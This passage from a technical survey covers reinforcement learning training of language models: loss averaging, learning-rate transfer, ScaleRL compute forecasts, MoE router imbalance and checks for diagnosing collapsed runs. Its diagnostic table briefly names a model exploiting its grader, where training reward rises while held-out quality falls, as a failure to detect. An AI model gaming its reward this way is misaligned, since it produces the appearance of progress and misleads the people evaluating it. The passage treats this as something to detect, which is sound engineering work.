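| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% / 44.8% | 48.8% / 43.6% | 49.3% / 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% / 46.1% | 48.4% / 43.5% | 48.8% / 46.4% |

They report that token averaging suits the larger model and response averaging the smaller one. The larger model's responses varied more in length, which makes equal weights per response more harmful, while the smaller model had a wider gap between the lengths of right and wrong answers. However, response averaging finished ahead for the larger model on one training set. Balanced averaging had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings, mostly by small margins.

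Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, got the highest ceiling by averaging the loss over all tokens in a prompt's group and then across prompts. Huang and colleagues' formula for token averaging is the same rule, and token averaging had the lowest final accuracy in three of their four settings. ScaleRL uses a different loss and forces the model to stop overly long reasoning, which may limit the length gap between wrong and right answers that makes token averaging risky. Khatri and colleagues also list loss averaging among the choices that mainly affect speed. The Qwen team's experiments also favoured not dividing by length, so response averaging has little support in the larger studies. Still, a trainer should check how much longer the wrong answers are before replacing it.

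### How far a good setting transfers

Learning rates transfer poorly between models. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reports that, with a better prompt, its school-mathematics runs reached 52.6% accuracy after 80 updates at a learning rate of 1e-5. At 3e-5, accuracy reached 47.8% after 30 updates and then fell to 37.2%. At 3e-6, accuracy was 45.4% and still rising. Verma, however, warns that 1e-5 makes small models collapse, and lists 5e-7 to 1e-6 as the safe range for a model with 14 billion weights.

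Models of the same size can need very different learning rates. Li, Quan and colleagues found that, with eight updates per batch, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was stable only at learning rates between 1e-6 and 3e-6, about a tenth of what the mathematics model of the same size tolerated. At the same learning rate, each update changed the Instruct model's policy about ten times as much as the mathematics model's, measured by KL divergence. Measuring that change in a short test run is therefore a better way to choose a learning rate than copying one from a similar model.

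Low-rank adapters (LoRA) need higher learning rates than full training. LoRA keeps the original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. Thinking Machines found that the best rate was about ten times that of full training, in both supervised and reinforcement learning, so 1e-6 would become 1e-5. For runs under about 100 updates, they suggest a factor nearer 15, though the evidence is anecdotal. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, adapters matched full training even at rank 1, where each of the two matrices is a single row or column, and they tolerated a wider range of rates. The rank-1 result is plausible because the rewards carry little information: 320,000 responses provide at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest adapter had three million weights. In supervised training, however, large batches hurt adapters more than they hurt full training, so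 the range of batch sizes that Tencent found may not apply to adapters.

On some tasks, no learning rate helps. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports on a four-billion-parameter web agent already trained with supervision. A low rate changed nothing, a middle one cut its success rate by 15 percentage points, and 2e-5 reduced it to zero. Learning rate warmup and decay prevented the collapse but brought no credible gain. Larger groups made the agent fail sooner at a high rate. This fits the analysis of Adam, in which quadrupling the number of responses per update at a fixed learning rate doubles the movement along the true gradient.

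The square-root rule can adjust the learning rate when only the batch size changes, but it can't supply the rate for a run that is larger in other ways too. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) searched for the best settings for training on games at different computing budgets. By their fitted curves, 100 times as much computing calls for a batch about six times as large and a learning rate 10% lower in one game, and a batch about three times as large and a rate 31% lower in another. The square-root rule alone would have raised both rates. Larger budgets also allow larger models and longer training, which may need lower rates.

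## Moving from a small run to a large one

Developers usually choose a recipe by comparing short runs, because full-scale runs are expensive. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a model with a trillion weights, puts the cost of the model's reinforcement learning at $2.6 million. But short runs can mislead, because a recipe that improves quickly at first may level off at a lower score than a slower one, and a recipe that looks stable may collapse soon after the point where the short run stopped.

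### The ScaleRL curve

In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues reported ceilings, which are forecasts of where each run would level off. They compared individual choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into ScaleRL, and then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The longest run took 100,000 of the study's more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 updates, they measured the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each.

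To these measurements they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A - R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the number of GPU-hours spent, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as C grows. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain. B is the steepness. At twice the midpoint, a run has made two thirds of that gain if B is 1 and four fifths if B is 2.

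The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the problems, because the pass rate follows a different pattern during that period. The error margin of 0.02 on the ceiling comes from three repeats of the same recipe.

### How the better recipe changes

With the standard batch of 768 responses, the fitted ceiling was 0.61, the steepness 1.92 and the midpoint 2,542 GPU-hours. With 2,048 responses per batch, the values were 0.645, 1.70 and 10,909. With the standard batch and a length limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, they were 0.645, 1.89 and 11,272. The table shows what the formula gives for these values, assuming a starting pass rate of 0.30.

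| GPU-hours | Standard | Larger batch | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 40,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

At 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard batch leads the larger one by 0.13, but the larger batch overtakes it at about 38,000 GPU-hours. The standard batch has already made 93% of its gain by 10,000 GPU-hours, while the larger batch has made less than half. A developer who stopped there would choose the standard batch, even for a longer run in which the larger one would do better.

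The crossing point is uncertain. With a starting pass rate of 0.20 it would come at about 45,000 GPU-hours, and with 0.40 at about 30,000. If the larger batch's true ceiling were 0.02 lower, the crossing would move to about 63,000 GPU-hours, and if the standard batch's ceiling were also 0.02 higher, the curves would never cross. The repeats of the standard recipe ran for only 16,000 GPU-hours, so its later values are extrapolations. However, separate benchmarks support the larger batch, because runs with smaller batches stopped improving on them early, even while their pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

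The larger batch starts slowly because the same budget allows fewer updates. The learning rate may also have contributed. Khatri and colleagues list a single rate, 5e-7. If they used it for the larger batch too, the square-root rule implies about 39% less progress per response while noise dominates the gradient. This reduction is too small to explain a midpoint more than four times as late, but like the Tencent results, it suggests that some of the early slowdown was avoidable.

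A pilot run has to go well past the midpoint before its results are much use for estimating the ceiling. With the larger batch, a pilot of 4,000 GPU-hours would end before the run had made a sixth of its total gain.

### More updates

A run can grow through more updates, longer responses or a larger model. More updates give slow-growing faults time to appear. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its responses were hitting the length limit. Changing DAPO's upper clipping limit to 1.26 delayed the instability to about 5,000 GPU-hours, using a 32-bit output layer delayed it to about 6,000, and switching to CISPO delayed it to about 7,000. A run modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. None of these failures would have appeared in a comparison that ended at 3,000 GPU-hours.

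*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on school mathematics for 500 updates. It counted a run as collapsed once the reward had stayed below 0.05 for ten updates in a row. GRPO collapsed at update 412, so a 400-update test would have missed the collapse. Four other methods collapsed between updates 50 and 362, and one lasted all 500. The learning rate was 5e-5, far above the usual 1e-6 for full training, so the timing is unlikely to carry over to ordinary runs.

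Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on another trillion-weight model, found that going back to a checkpoint from before a late collapse often failed, because the fault was already in the weights many updates before the scores dropped. The team instead returned to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, trained it on about a million successful responses from the failed run, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. This keeps much of what the run had learned but discards the damaged weights.

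Responses from several late checkpoints worked better than those from the last one alone, perhaps because they were more varied and let the model explore more. Including responses from very early checkpoints made the new model noticeably worse. The supervised stage could also make the model forget how to handle long texts, so the team mixed in data from an earlier stage of training.

Microsoft AI needed these restarts less often as it improved its algorithm and removed numerical differences between the sampling and training software. This is consistent with the evidence that such differences can destabilise a run, although the team changed too many things at once to show how much each change helped.

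In a long run, the model also sees each problem many times, and more of the problems become too easy to produce a useful group of attempts. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling by permanently dropping any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts.

### Longer responses

In ScaleRL, a higher limit on response length raised the ceiling, but the midpoint came more than four times as late. Microsoft AI avoided some of this delay by starting with a limit of 8,000 tokens and doubling it in stages to 128,000. The model rarely needed long responses early in training, so a high limit would mostly have wasted computing time.

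Raising the limit also makes the samples in an asynchronous run older. If a response takes four times as long to generate, the model can go through about four times as many updates before the trainer uses it, and the longest responses are usually to the hardest problems. Microsoft AI lowered the learning rate from 1e-6 to 9e-7 at the higher limits to reduce the effect, and discarded responses more than 40 updates old. A pilot with short responses can't show whether such settings are adequate, because its samples never get that old.

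Another problem appeared only as responses grew longer. The model began to use foreign words in its English reasoning, and these responses coincided with sudden increases in the mismatch between the sampling and training software, which eventually destabilised training. Microsoft AI rewarded the model for keeping to English. Sampling only from the most probable tokens, which together held 97% of the probability, prevented isolated foreign words about as well. This suggests that improbable tokens were at least part of the problem, consistent with the earlier analysis of mismatch.

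### Larger models

Larger models can be easier to train. Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 0.71 for Llama-4 Scout, which overtook the eight-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The share of Scout's responses that hit the length limit never reached 2%, while the smaller model's rose to nearly 7% in the run with the larger batch. Khatri and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at controlling response length and following an instruction to stop.

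But Scout was also harder to rescue, as its failed restarts with GSPO showed. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model and the smaller model is dense, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of architecture.

Xiaomi found a fault in its trillion-parameter model that a pilot run on a dense model could not have shown, because dense models have no router. In the first 20 updates of a run, the router sent more and more tokens to a few experts. In the tracked layer, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average, and the share of experts with less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22%. The team then restored the router's original weights in the model from update 20 and left all other weights unchanged. The loads returned almost to their initial balance, and benchmark scores did not change.

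This is strong evidence that changes in the router caused the imbalance, because the team altered nothing else. Xiaomi therefore froze the router for the full run, and the loads stayed balanced while scores rose. Microsoft AI instead penalized unbalanced loads. It used a strong penalty during its supervised stages and one a thousand times weaker during reinforcement learning, where a strong penalty had slowed improvement.

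Twenty updates was a lot of training in Xiaomi's run, because each update used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 episodes, and an episode averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. The published timeline covers only 30 updates, or about 750,000 episodes, while ScaleRL's longest run had 7,400 updates of 2,048 responses each. The number of updates is therefore a poor way to compare the size of runs or to judge how soon a fault appeared.

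In preliminary tests, Xiaomi also found that Adam used samples less efficiently as the batch grew, as the critical batch size predicts. It switched to a variant of Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, and made the switch before reinforcement learning began so that the model could adapt to it. GPU memory faults also interrupted the runs, and late in the smaller model's run the episodes had grown so long that a batch no longer fitted in the computers' main memory.

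### What the forecasts cover

ScaleRL's forecasts were accurate for stable runs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the next 50,000, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of the Scout run matched its results up to 45,000.

The shape of the curve was important. Researchers usually fit pretraining results with a power law, R = A - D/C^B, where D is a constant. Fitted to the longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 lowered this to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65. The two formulas agree late in a run, because 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 - x when x is small, so that

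R ≈ A - (A - R₀)(C_mid / C)^B.

Fitting the power law therefore gives the right ceiling only with data from near the end of the run, when a forecast is no longer much use.

However, the sigmoid can't predict a collapse, because with a positive steepness and a ceiling above the starting score it can only rise. A good fit to the first few thousand GPU-hours is therefore no evidence that the run will remain stable, so a developer has to test stability separately.

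The ScaleRL forecasts are also for held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Results on other kinds of task are much less regular. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on mathematics, and both improved at it overall. The table shows the models' scores on three other tasks.

| Task | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% / 66.1% | 69.3% / 65.0% |
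| Tool use | 30.9% / 22.7% | 43.3% / 52.6% |
| Instruction following | 66.2% / 59.6% | 69.3% / 68.1% |

Training on the same data changed the two models' performance on planning and tool use in opposite directions. A smooth curve for mathematics performance would not have shown either change.

Some newer reports are more encouraging. Xiaomi trained its model to write code through four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and tested it through three others. Its average success rate with the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%. The tasks were still software engineering, so this shows transfer to new harnesses rather than to new kinds of work. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows accuracy rising smoothly on tasks outside the training set, although an average over many tasks can hide losses on some.

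A forecast for one model can't simply be reused for another, because the curve depends on the starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that this relationship became more consistent as the amount grew. Pretraining loss predicted scores less well before reinforcement learning. The model that scores best before a large run may therefore not be the best one to start from.

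### The log-linear alternative

Many runs end before their scores level off, and for these some researchers use a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C / C_ref).

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, b log 2, and the score has no ceiling. Meta reports gains of this kind on its training data for both pass@1 and pass@16, and Microsoft AI reports them over thousands of updates. Microsoft AI's run included restarts, new starting models and higher length limits, so its straight line does not show how one fixed recipe would scale.

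The two formulas are hard to tell apart over a short range. The sigmoid, plotted against log C, is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is B(A - R₀)/4. For the standard ScaleRL batch, again starting from 0.30, that slope is 0.149, so a straight line with the same slope rises by 0.103 per doubling.

| Compute | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 2 times the midpoint | 0.545 | 0.558 |
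| 4 times the midpoint | 0.590 | 0.661 |

At twice the midpoint, the difference is within ScaleRL's error margin. At four times, the line has already passed the ceiling of 0.61.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both formulas in October 2026. They fitted the formulas to the first 200 updates of two Qwen runs, then continued training to update 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two curves were often almost identical within the fitted range. Beyond it, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included coding problems levelled off and followed the sigmoid more closely. Both formulas gave reliable forecasts for mathematics and for average scores up to about twice the fitted compute, but were less reliable on coding and planning.

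They also derive both formulas from a simplified model in which training changes only the probability that the policy chooses a valid strategy. If that probability rises from a to b over the fitted range, the error of either formula shrinks at least as fast as (b - a)² when the range narrows. This explains why both can fit well, but it gives no reason to trust either one far outside the range.

The fitted ceilings were especially unreliable on coding. For the mathematics-only run, the sigmoid fitted to scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint more than a million GPU-hours away, although the model's score had risen only from 29.4% to 35.3%. For the run with coding problems, the ceiling on the same benchmark was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in updates. The ceiling depends too much on the unit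 of compute to be used for choosing between recipes.

Forecasts also depend on how researchers measure performance. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues found that the average score per episode in games was hard to extrapolate, because game rewards don't rise evenly with skill. They had more success with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They ran every trained agent on the same set of game levels, compared the agents in pairs, and counted a win for the one that scored higher on each level. The ratings rose by a nearly constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute, and forecasts held up over a hundredfold increase in compute. However, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute in one of the two games. The researchers also argue that an arbitrary reinforcement learning task need not follow any scaling law.

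## Diagnosing a run that is going wrong

By the time the reward drops, a fault may have been growing for hundreds of updates. Zheng and colleagues therefore count a run as stable only if reward and benchmark scores improve steadily and the model's internal state changes smoothly. They judge the internal state by entropy and by the KL divergence between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training software. No single signal identifies the cause of a problem, because a fault can affect several curves that other faults also affect.

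### An order of checks

The first things to check are the measurements, because errors in them are easy to fix and can waste weeks. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tried a method that trains on only the shortest 8 of every 16 responses. Early in training, the average logged length was lower than in the baseline run, but only because the software calculated it after discarding the longer half of the responses.

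Developers can then read a few dozen recent responses and compare the training reward with held-out quality. Next, they can count how many responses still contribute to the update, compare the sampling and training software on identical weights, and finally check the size of the updates. These checks follow the order in which data moves through the run, because an early fault, such as a broken grader or a batch full of cut-off responses, distorts every later signal. Lowering the learning rate first often makes the curves look better without revealing what was wrong.

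| Signal | Likely causes | Test that tells them apart | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises but held-out quality falls | Exploited grader, overfitting, or more scattered answers | Regrade training responses with a stricter grader. If they pass, compare majority answers with single answers on held-out prompts | Repair the grader, add prompts, or limit response length |
| Entropy falls or climbs sharply | Fall: useful sharpening or lost variety. Climb: entropy bonus or harmful negative updates | For a fall, track pass@k. For a climb, branch the run without the bonus | Fresher samples for lost variety; no bonus for a climb it caused |
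| KL from the reference model grows quickly | Useful learning, grader exploit, or drift in a few contexts | Split the KL per token by context, such as text after tool output, and compare it with held-out quality | Lower learning rate, or a correctly computed penalty if the grader is a learned one |
| Mismatch between the two programs grows | Recording error, numerical differences, or different experts | Score the same tokens in both programs with the same weights, then repeat within each program | Correct the records, raise precision, or cap the ratios |
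| Gradient norm spikes | A few improbable tokens, or a fault across the batch | Recompute the gradient without the least probable tokens | Mask those tokens, or return to an earlier checkpoint with a lower rate |
| More tokens hit the clipping limits | Mismatch, old samples, or large updates | Compute ratios from the recorded probabilities before and after each update | Fix the mismatch, or make fewer updates per batch |
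| More groups have equal rewards | Prompts too easy or too hard, or a broken grader | Count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, and regrade some of each | Change the mix of prompts |
| Response length jumps or shrinks | Better reasoning, repetition, or a bias in the loss | Compare correct and wrong responses to the same prompts | Change the loss averaging, or lower the rate |
| More responses hit the length limit | Limit too low, or failure to stop | Let some cut-off responses continue under a higher limit | Raise the limit, or force a final answer |

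A program can give different probabilities when it scores the same response more than once, which complicates comparing the two programs. *LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025) describes measurements by the KAT-Coder team in which the variance across repeated scores from the inference engine was about 100 times as high for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones. When the team scored each response eight times and averaged the probabilities, a model with 235 billion weights trained stably, whereas runs with ordinary recorded or recomputed probabilities crashed after 60 to 80 updates. If repeated scores from one engine differ as much as scores from different engines, the gap between the programs is more likely to be noise than a consistent difference.

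Correcting the mismatch during this test would change the run being diagnosed. The *training inference mismatch* documentation page for Swift, a training library, describes a setting that logs the mismatch without correcting it.

### Curves that look healthy

The KL divergence between successive policies may not reveal a failure. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes a GRPO run with recomputed probabilities in which the k1 and k3 estimates of this divergence stayed almost flat for 700 updates, although the reward was already falling. The gradient norm spiked only later. With k1, positive and negative values for different tokens can also cancel in the batch average.

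A more sensitive measure in that run was -(w - 1)A, where w is the importance ratio and A is the advantage. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50, while the training software gave it 0.40 with the same weights and gives it 0.48 with the current weights. The ratio is 1.2 if it uses the recomputed probability (0.40) and 0.96 if it uses the recorded one (0.50). For an advantage of -1, the measure is 0.2 with the recomputed probability and -0.04 with the recorded one. The researchers averaged the measure separately over tokens with positive and negative advantages. With exact sampling, the recomputed and recorded versions agreed. With ordinary sampling, the recomputed version shifted differently for positive and negative advantages, and it shifted more for negative ones.

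Entropy has a different blind spot. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *RAGEN-2*, found that agents can keep a stable entropy while their reasoning turns into templates that ignore the input. For reasoning Z and input X, the total variety splits into two parts:

H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z).

H(Z | X) measures how varied the reasoning is on one prompt, and I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. If a model picks at random between the same two templates for every prompt, H(Z | X) is 0.69 nats and I(X; Z) is zero. If it sees two equally common prompts and picks between a different pair of templates for each, both are 0.69. H(Z | X) is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Developers can test whether reasoning depends on the prompt by computing the probability of a piece of reasoning under its own prompt and under other prompts. If the probabilities are about equal,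 the reasoning has stopped depending on the prompt.

Response length can rise or fall before a run fails. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, it jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around update 100, about 200 updates before accuracy collapsed. In one of Nohara and colleagues' failing runs, it fell. Longer responses can also lower accuracy without a collapse. On the 2024 AIME, their best Qwen3-4B-Base model with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the model without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

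Nohara and colleagues explain such losses by comparing single answers with the most common answer to each problem. Across separately trained models, the accuracy of the most common answer usually rose as responses grew longer, even where the accuracy of single answers levelled off or fell. The longer responses gave more varied answers, which offset the improvement in the most common one. In such cases, a length penalty is a more suitable remedy than a rollback.

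### When responses hit the length limit

A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer often earns no reward, however good its reasoning. The trainer can leave it out of the update, which shrinks the useful batch, or count it as wrong, which penalises reasoning that might have succeeded with a higher limit.

Khatri and colleagues found that, with batches of 768 responses, cut-off rates of 10% to 15% typically destabilised training, and performance did not recover without intervention. Their stable runs had much lower rates:

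| Run | Share of responses cut off |
|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, ScaleRL recipe | Below 5% for over 90% of training |
| Same model, batch of 2,048 | Occasionally near 7% |
| Same model, batch of 768, longer limit | Briefly about 4%, then below 2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | Below 2% throughout, and below 1% for over 90% of training |

They attribute the damage to the smaller effective batch. The run with 2,048 responses fits this, since it still had about 1,900 left at its worst. But the number of lost responses can't be the whole explanation, because removing 15% of 768 responses leaves 653 and raises the gradient noise by only about 8%. A ScaleRL run with batches of 512 also had a fitted ceiling of 0.605, nearly the same as the 0.61 for batches of 768.

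Which responses are lost probably matters more than how many. A batch of 768 contains 48 prompts with 16 responses each. If 96 responses are cut off evenly, every prompt loses two. If they all belong to the 12 hardest prompts, each of those prompts loses half its responses. For a prompt with a 10% success rate, the chance of getting both a success and a failure then drops from 81% to 57%. The batch is only one-eighth smaller, but it has lost much of its information about hard problems.

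Cut-offs may also be a symptom of a model that no longer ends its responses when it should. Khatri and colleagues saw the two problems together but did not vary the cut-off rate alone. Nohara and colleagues chose a limit that cut off fewer than 10% of responses at the start, and most of their main runs were stable, so a rate that falls during training may be harmless. In a set-up like ScaleRL's, investigating a rising rate once it reaches 5% would leave some time before it enters the dangerous range.

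Raising the token limit helps only if the cut-off responses would have finished with more tokens. When Nohara and colleagues doubled the limit in evaluation from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of cut-off responses hardly changed. Forcing such responses to end is more promising. ScaleRL does this by inserting a phrase telling the model to stop thinking and answer. The phrase is inserted at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens so that the model learns to cope with different lengths. Replacing this method with a penalty on long responses did not improve the results.

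### Four tool-using runs that collapsed

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes four failed attempts to train Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools over several turns. Each batch had 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the learning rate was 1e-6. Some runs made one update from all 1,024 responses, while others made four updates from 256 each. After a period of steady learning, the gradient norm exploded and the reward collapsed.

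The team first tried standard fixes for common causes, and none worked. Runs with one update per batch also failed. Their samples came from the current weights, so old samples could not explain the failure. The team then investigated the difference between the sampling and training software.

Lu's account of this work gives the KL divergence between the two programs on three types of GPU:

| GPU | KL divergence per token |
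|---|---|
| H20 | 0.0005 to 0.001 |
| L20 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| A100 | 0.01 to 1 |

The per-token divergence on the L20, the GPU type used in the failed runs, adds up to between 1 and 10 over a 1,000-token response. According to Lu, a run that collapsed on L20 GPUs could become stable at once when resumed from a checkpoint on H20 GPUs. This is strong evidence against a fault in the data or the reward, because neither changed. Resuming the same checkpoint on L20 GPUs as well would show whether the restart itself had helped.

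Tools probably made the problem worse. Lu notes that the mismatch is largest for improbable tokens, and that unfamiliar tool output makes the model produce more of them. *SimpleTIR* (2025) tracked the gradient norm in similar runs with Qwen2.5-7B and likewise traced such explosions to improbable tokens that accumulate over successive turns.

Discarding whole responses with a large mismatch ratio stabilised training and raised the reward above its pre-collapse peak. It worked better than capping the ratio. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematics runs, however, only capping token weights worked, and most other corrections delayed the collapse but made it more complete. Which correction works therefore seems to depend on the task, or on how long the developers monitor the run.

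Other tool-using runs seem to have failed for different reasons. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* finds that GRPO can lower the probability of correct responses along with incorrect ones from early in training, and that this decline then reinforces itself. Tracking the log-probability of correct responses would reveal this. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* traces failures to sudden jumps in the probability of a few control tokens, which break the format of tool calls although the model retains the underlying skill. If supplying the correct format restores the success rate, a short period of supervised training is a reasonable first remedy.

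### A run that reused each batch 16 times

Nohara and colleagues saw a slower failure while preparing their study of reasoning length. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with 16 responses per prompt. They sampled 512 prompts at a time and split each batch into groups of 32 for training, which gave 16 updates per batch. Responses began to get shorter, scores on two mathematics benchmarks fell, and the gap between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training software grew substantially.

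They then sampled 64 prompts at a time and used all of them in one update. Responses kept getting longer, and the benchmark scores stayed stable. Both runs capped the mismatch ratio, so the cap was not enough to fix the first run.

| | 512 and 32 | 64 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled at a time | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Responses per update | 512 | 1,024 |
| Updates per batch | 16 | 1 |

The more likely explanation is that the later updates in each batch used old samples. The second run also averaged twice as many responses per update, but by the formula that Li, Quan and colleagues proposed for the time to failure, doubling the update batch at a fixed learning rate would delay failure by a factor of only about 1.4, measured in responses. A run that sampled 32 prompts and updated on all 32 would have shown which was the cause.

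Zhang and colleagues ran a better-isolated test. They suspected that repeated data might determine when training collapsed, so they changed only the number of problems. At 64 prompts per update, a run on the full set of 13,000 problems has gone through it about 1.5 times by update 300, while a run on a quarter of the problems has gone through them about six times. The run on fewer problems collapsed slightly later, so the number of passes through the data did not determine when training collapsed.

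### Restarting from a checkpoint

Restarting can work if the failure came from an isolated event or if the developers have removed the cause. In Nohara and colleagues' experiments, one run with a length penalty failed after a brief spike in the gap between the two programs. They restarted from scratch with the same settings, and the second run finished. The spike was smaller than the usual difference between their bfloat16 and float16 runs, so an alarm set at the bfloat16 level would not have gone off.

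Restarting from a checkpoint mainly delays the failure if the cause remains. The checkpoint also has to predate the damage, not just the fall in reward, as Microsoft AI's failed restarts showed. In Zhang and colleagues' run, a checkpoint from update 280 would have come before the collapse but long after the jump in response length.

Developers can learn more by restarting twice from the same checkpoint, once with the old settings and once with the suspected cause removed. If only the changed run stays stable, that supports the diagnosis. If both stay stable, the original failure may have been bad luck, or the restart may have helped by resetting the optimiser's state. If both fail, the damage probably predates the checkpoint, or the diagnosis is wrong, and the next attempt should start from an earlier checkpoint.

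The changed run also has to last well beyond the old point of failure to show that the change did more than delay it. Li, Quan and colleagues' measurements suggest that cutting the learning rate to a tenth delays failure about fivefold, so we would expect a run that failed at update 300 to fail around update 1,500 instead. Zhang and colleagues' run at a tenth of the original rate was still improving at about that point, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a delay.

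### What counts as evidence of stability

A single run gives little evidence of how often a recipe fails. If two recipes each fail 30% of the time, running each once gives one success and one failure 42% of the time, and the successful recipe looks better by luck. Even after three successes in a row, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is 63%. Ten successes in a row lower that limit to 26%.

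A few runs can be enough when the effect is large, as in the comparison of exact and ordinary sampling. Exact sampling succeeded and ordinary sampling failed with all three random seeds. If both had the same failure rate, the chance of that result would be at most 1 in 64. Khatri and colleagues' error margin of 0.02 measures how much the fitted ceiling varies between successful runs, not how often runs fail.

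The main obstacle to repeating runs is the compute required. Zheng and colleagues needed five to six GPU-hours per update, so comparing two recipes over 1,000 updates with three seeds each would take 30,000 to 36,000 GPU-hours. Developers with enough compute for only one long run can still repeat the updates around a suspected failure, starting each repeat from the same checkpoint.

For others to judge a claim of stability, a report needs to include:

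- the definition of failure, and the number of runs started, failed, restarted and left out
- the length of each run in updates, responses and tokens, and how far it went beyond the point where the baseline failed
- the numbers of prompts and responses per batch, the updates made from each batch, and the maximum age of the samples
- the learning rate, loss averaging, clipping limits, and any KL or entropy terms
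- the length limit, the cut-off rate over time, and what the trainer does with cut-off responses
- the GPU type, the number formats, and the versions of the sampling and training software
- unsmoothed curves for the signals in the table, along with held-out results and the rule for choosing checkpoints

Papers omit failed runs, or describe them vaguely, more often than any other detail. Khatri and colleagues say that GSPO diverged multiple times but give no count, so readers can't estimate the risk. Nohara and colleagues report that both bfloat16 training runs of one model diverged. They also report that a run with a length penalty failed and that its repeat succeeded. Liu and colleagues later revised their post to limit each claim to the runs that support it, and corrected several derivations and readings of their figures.
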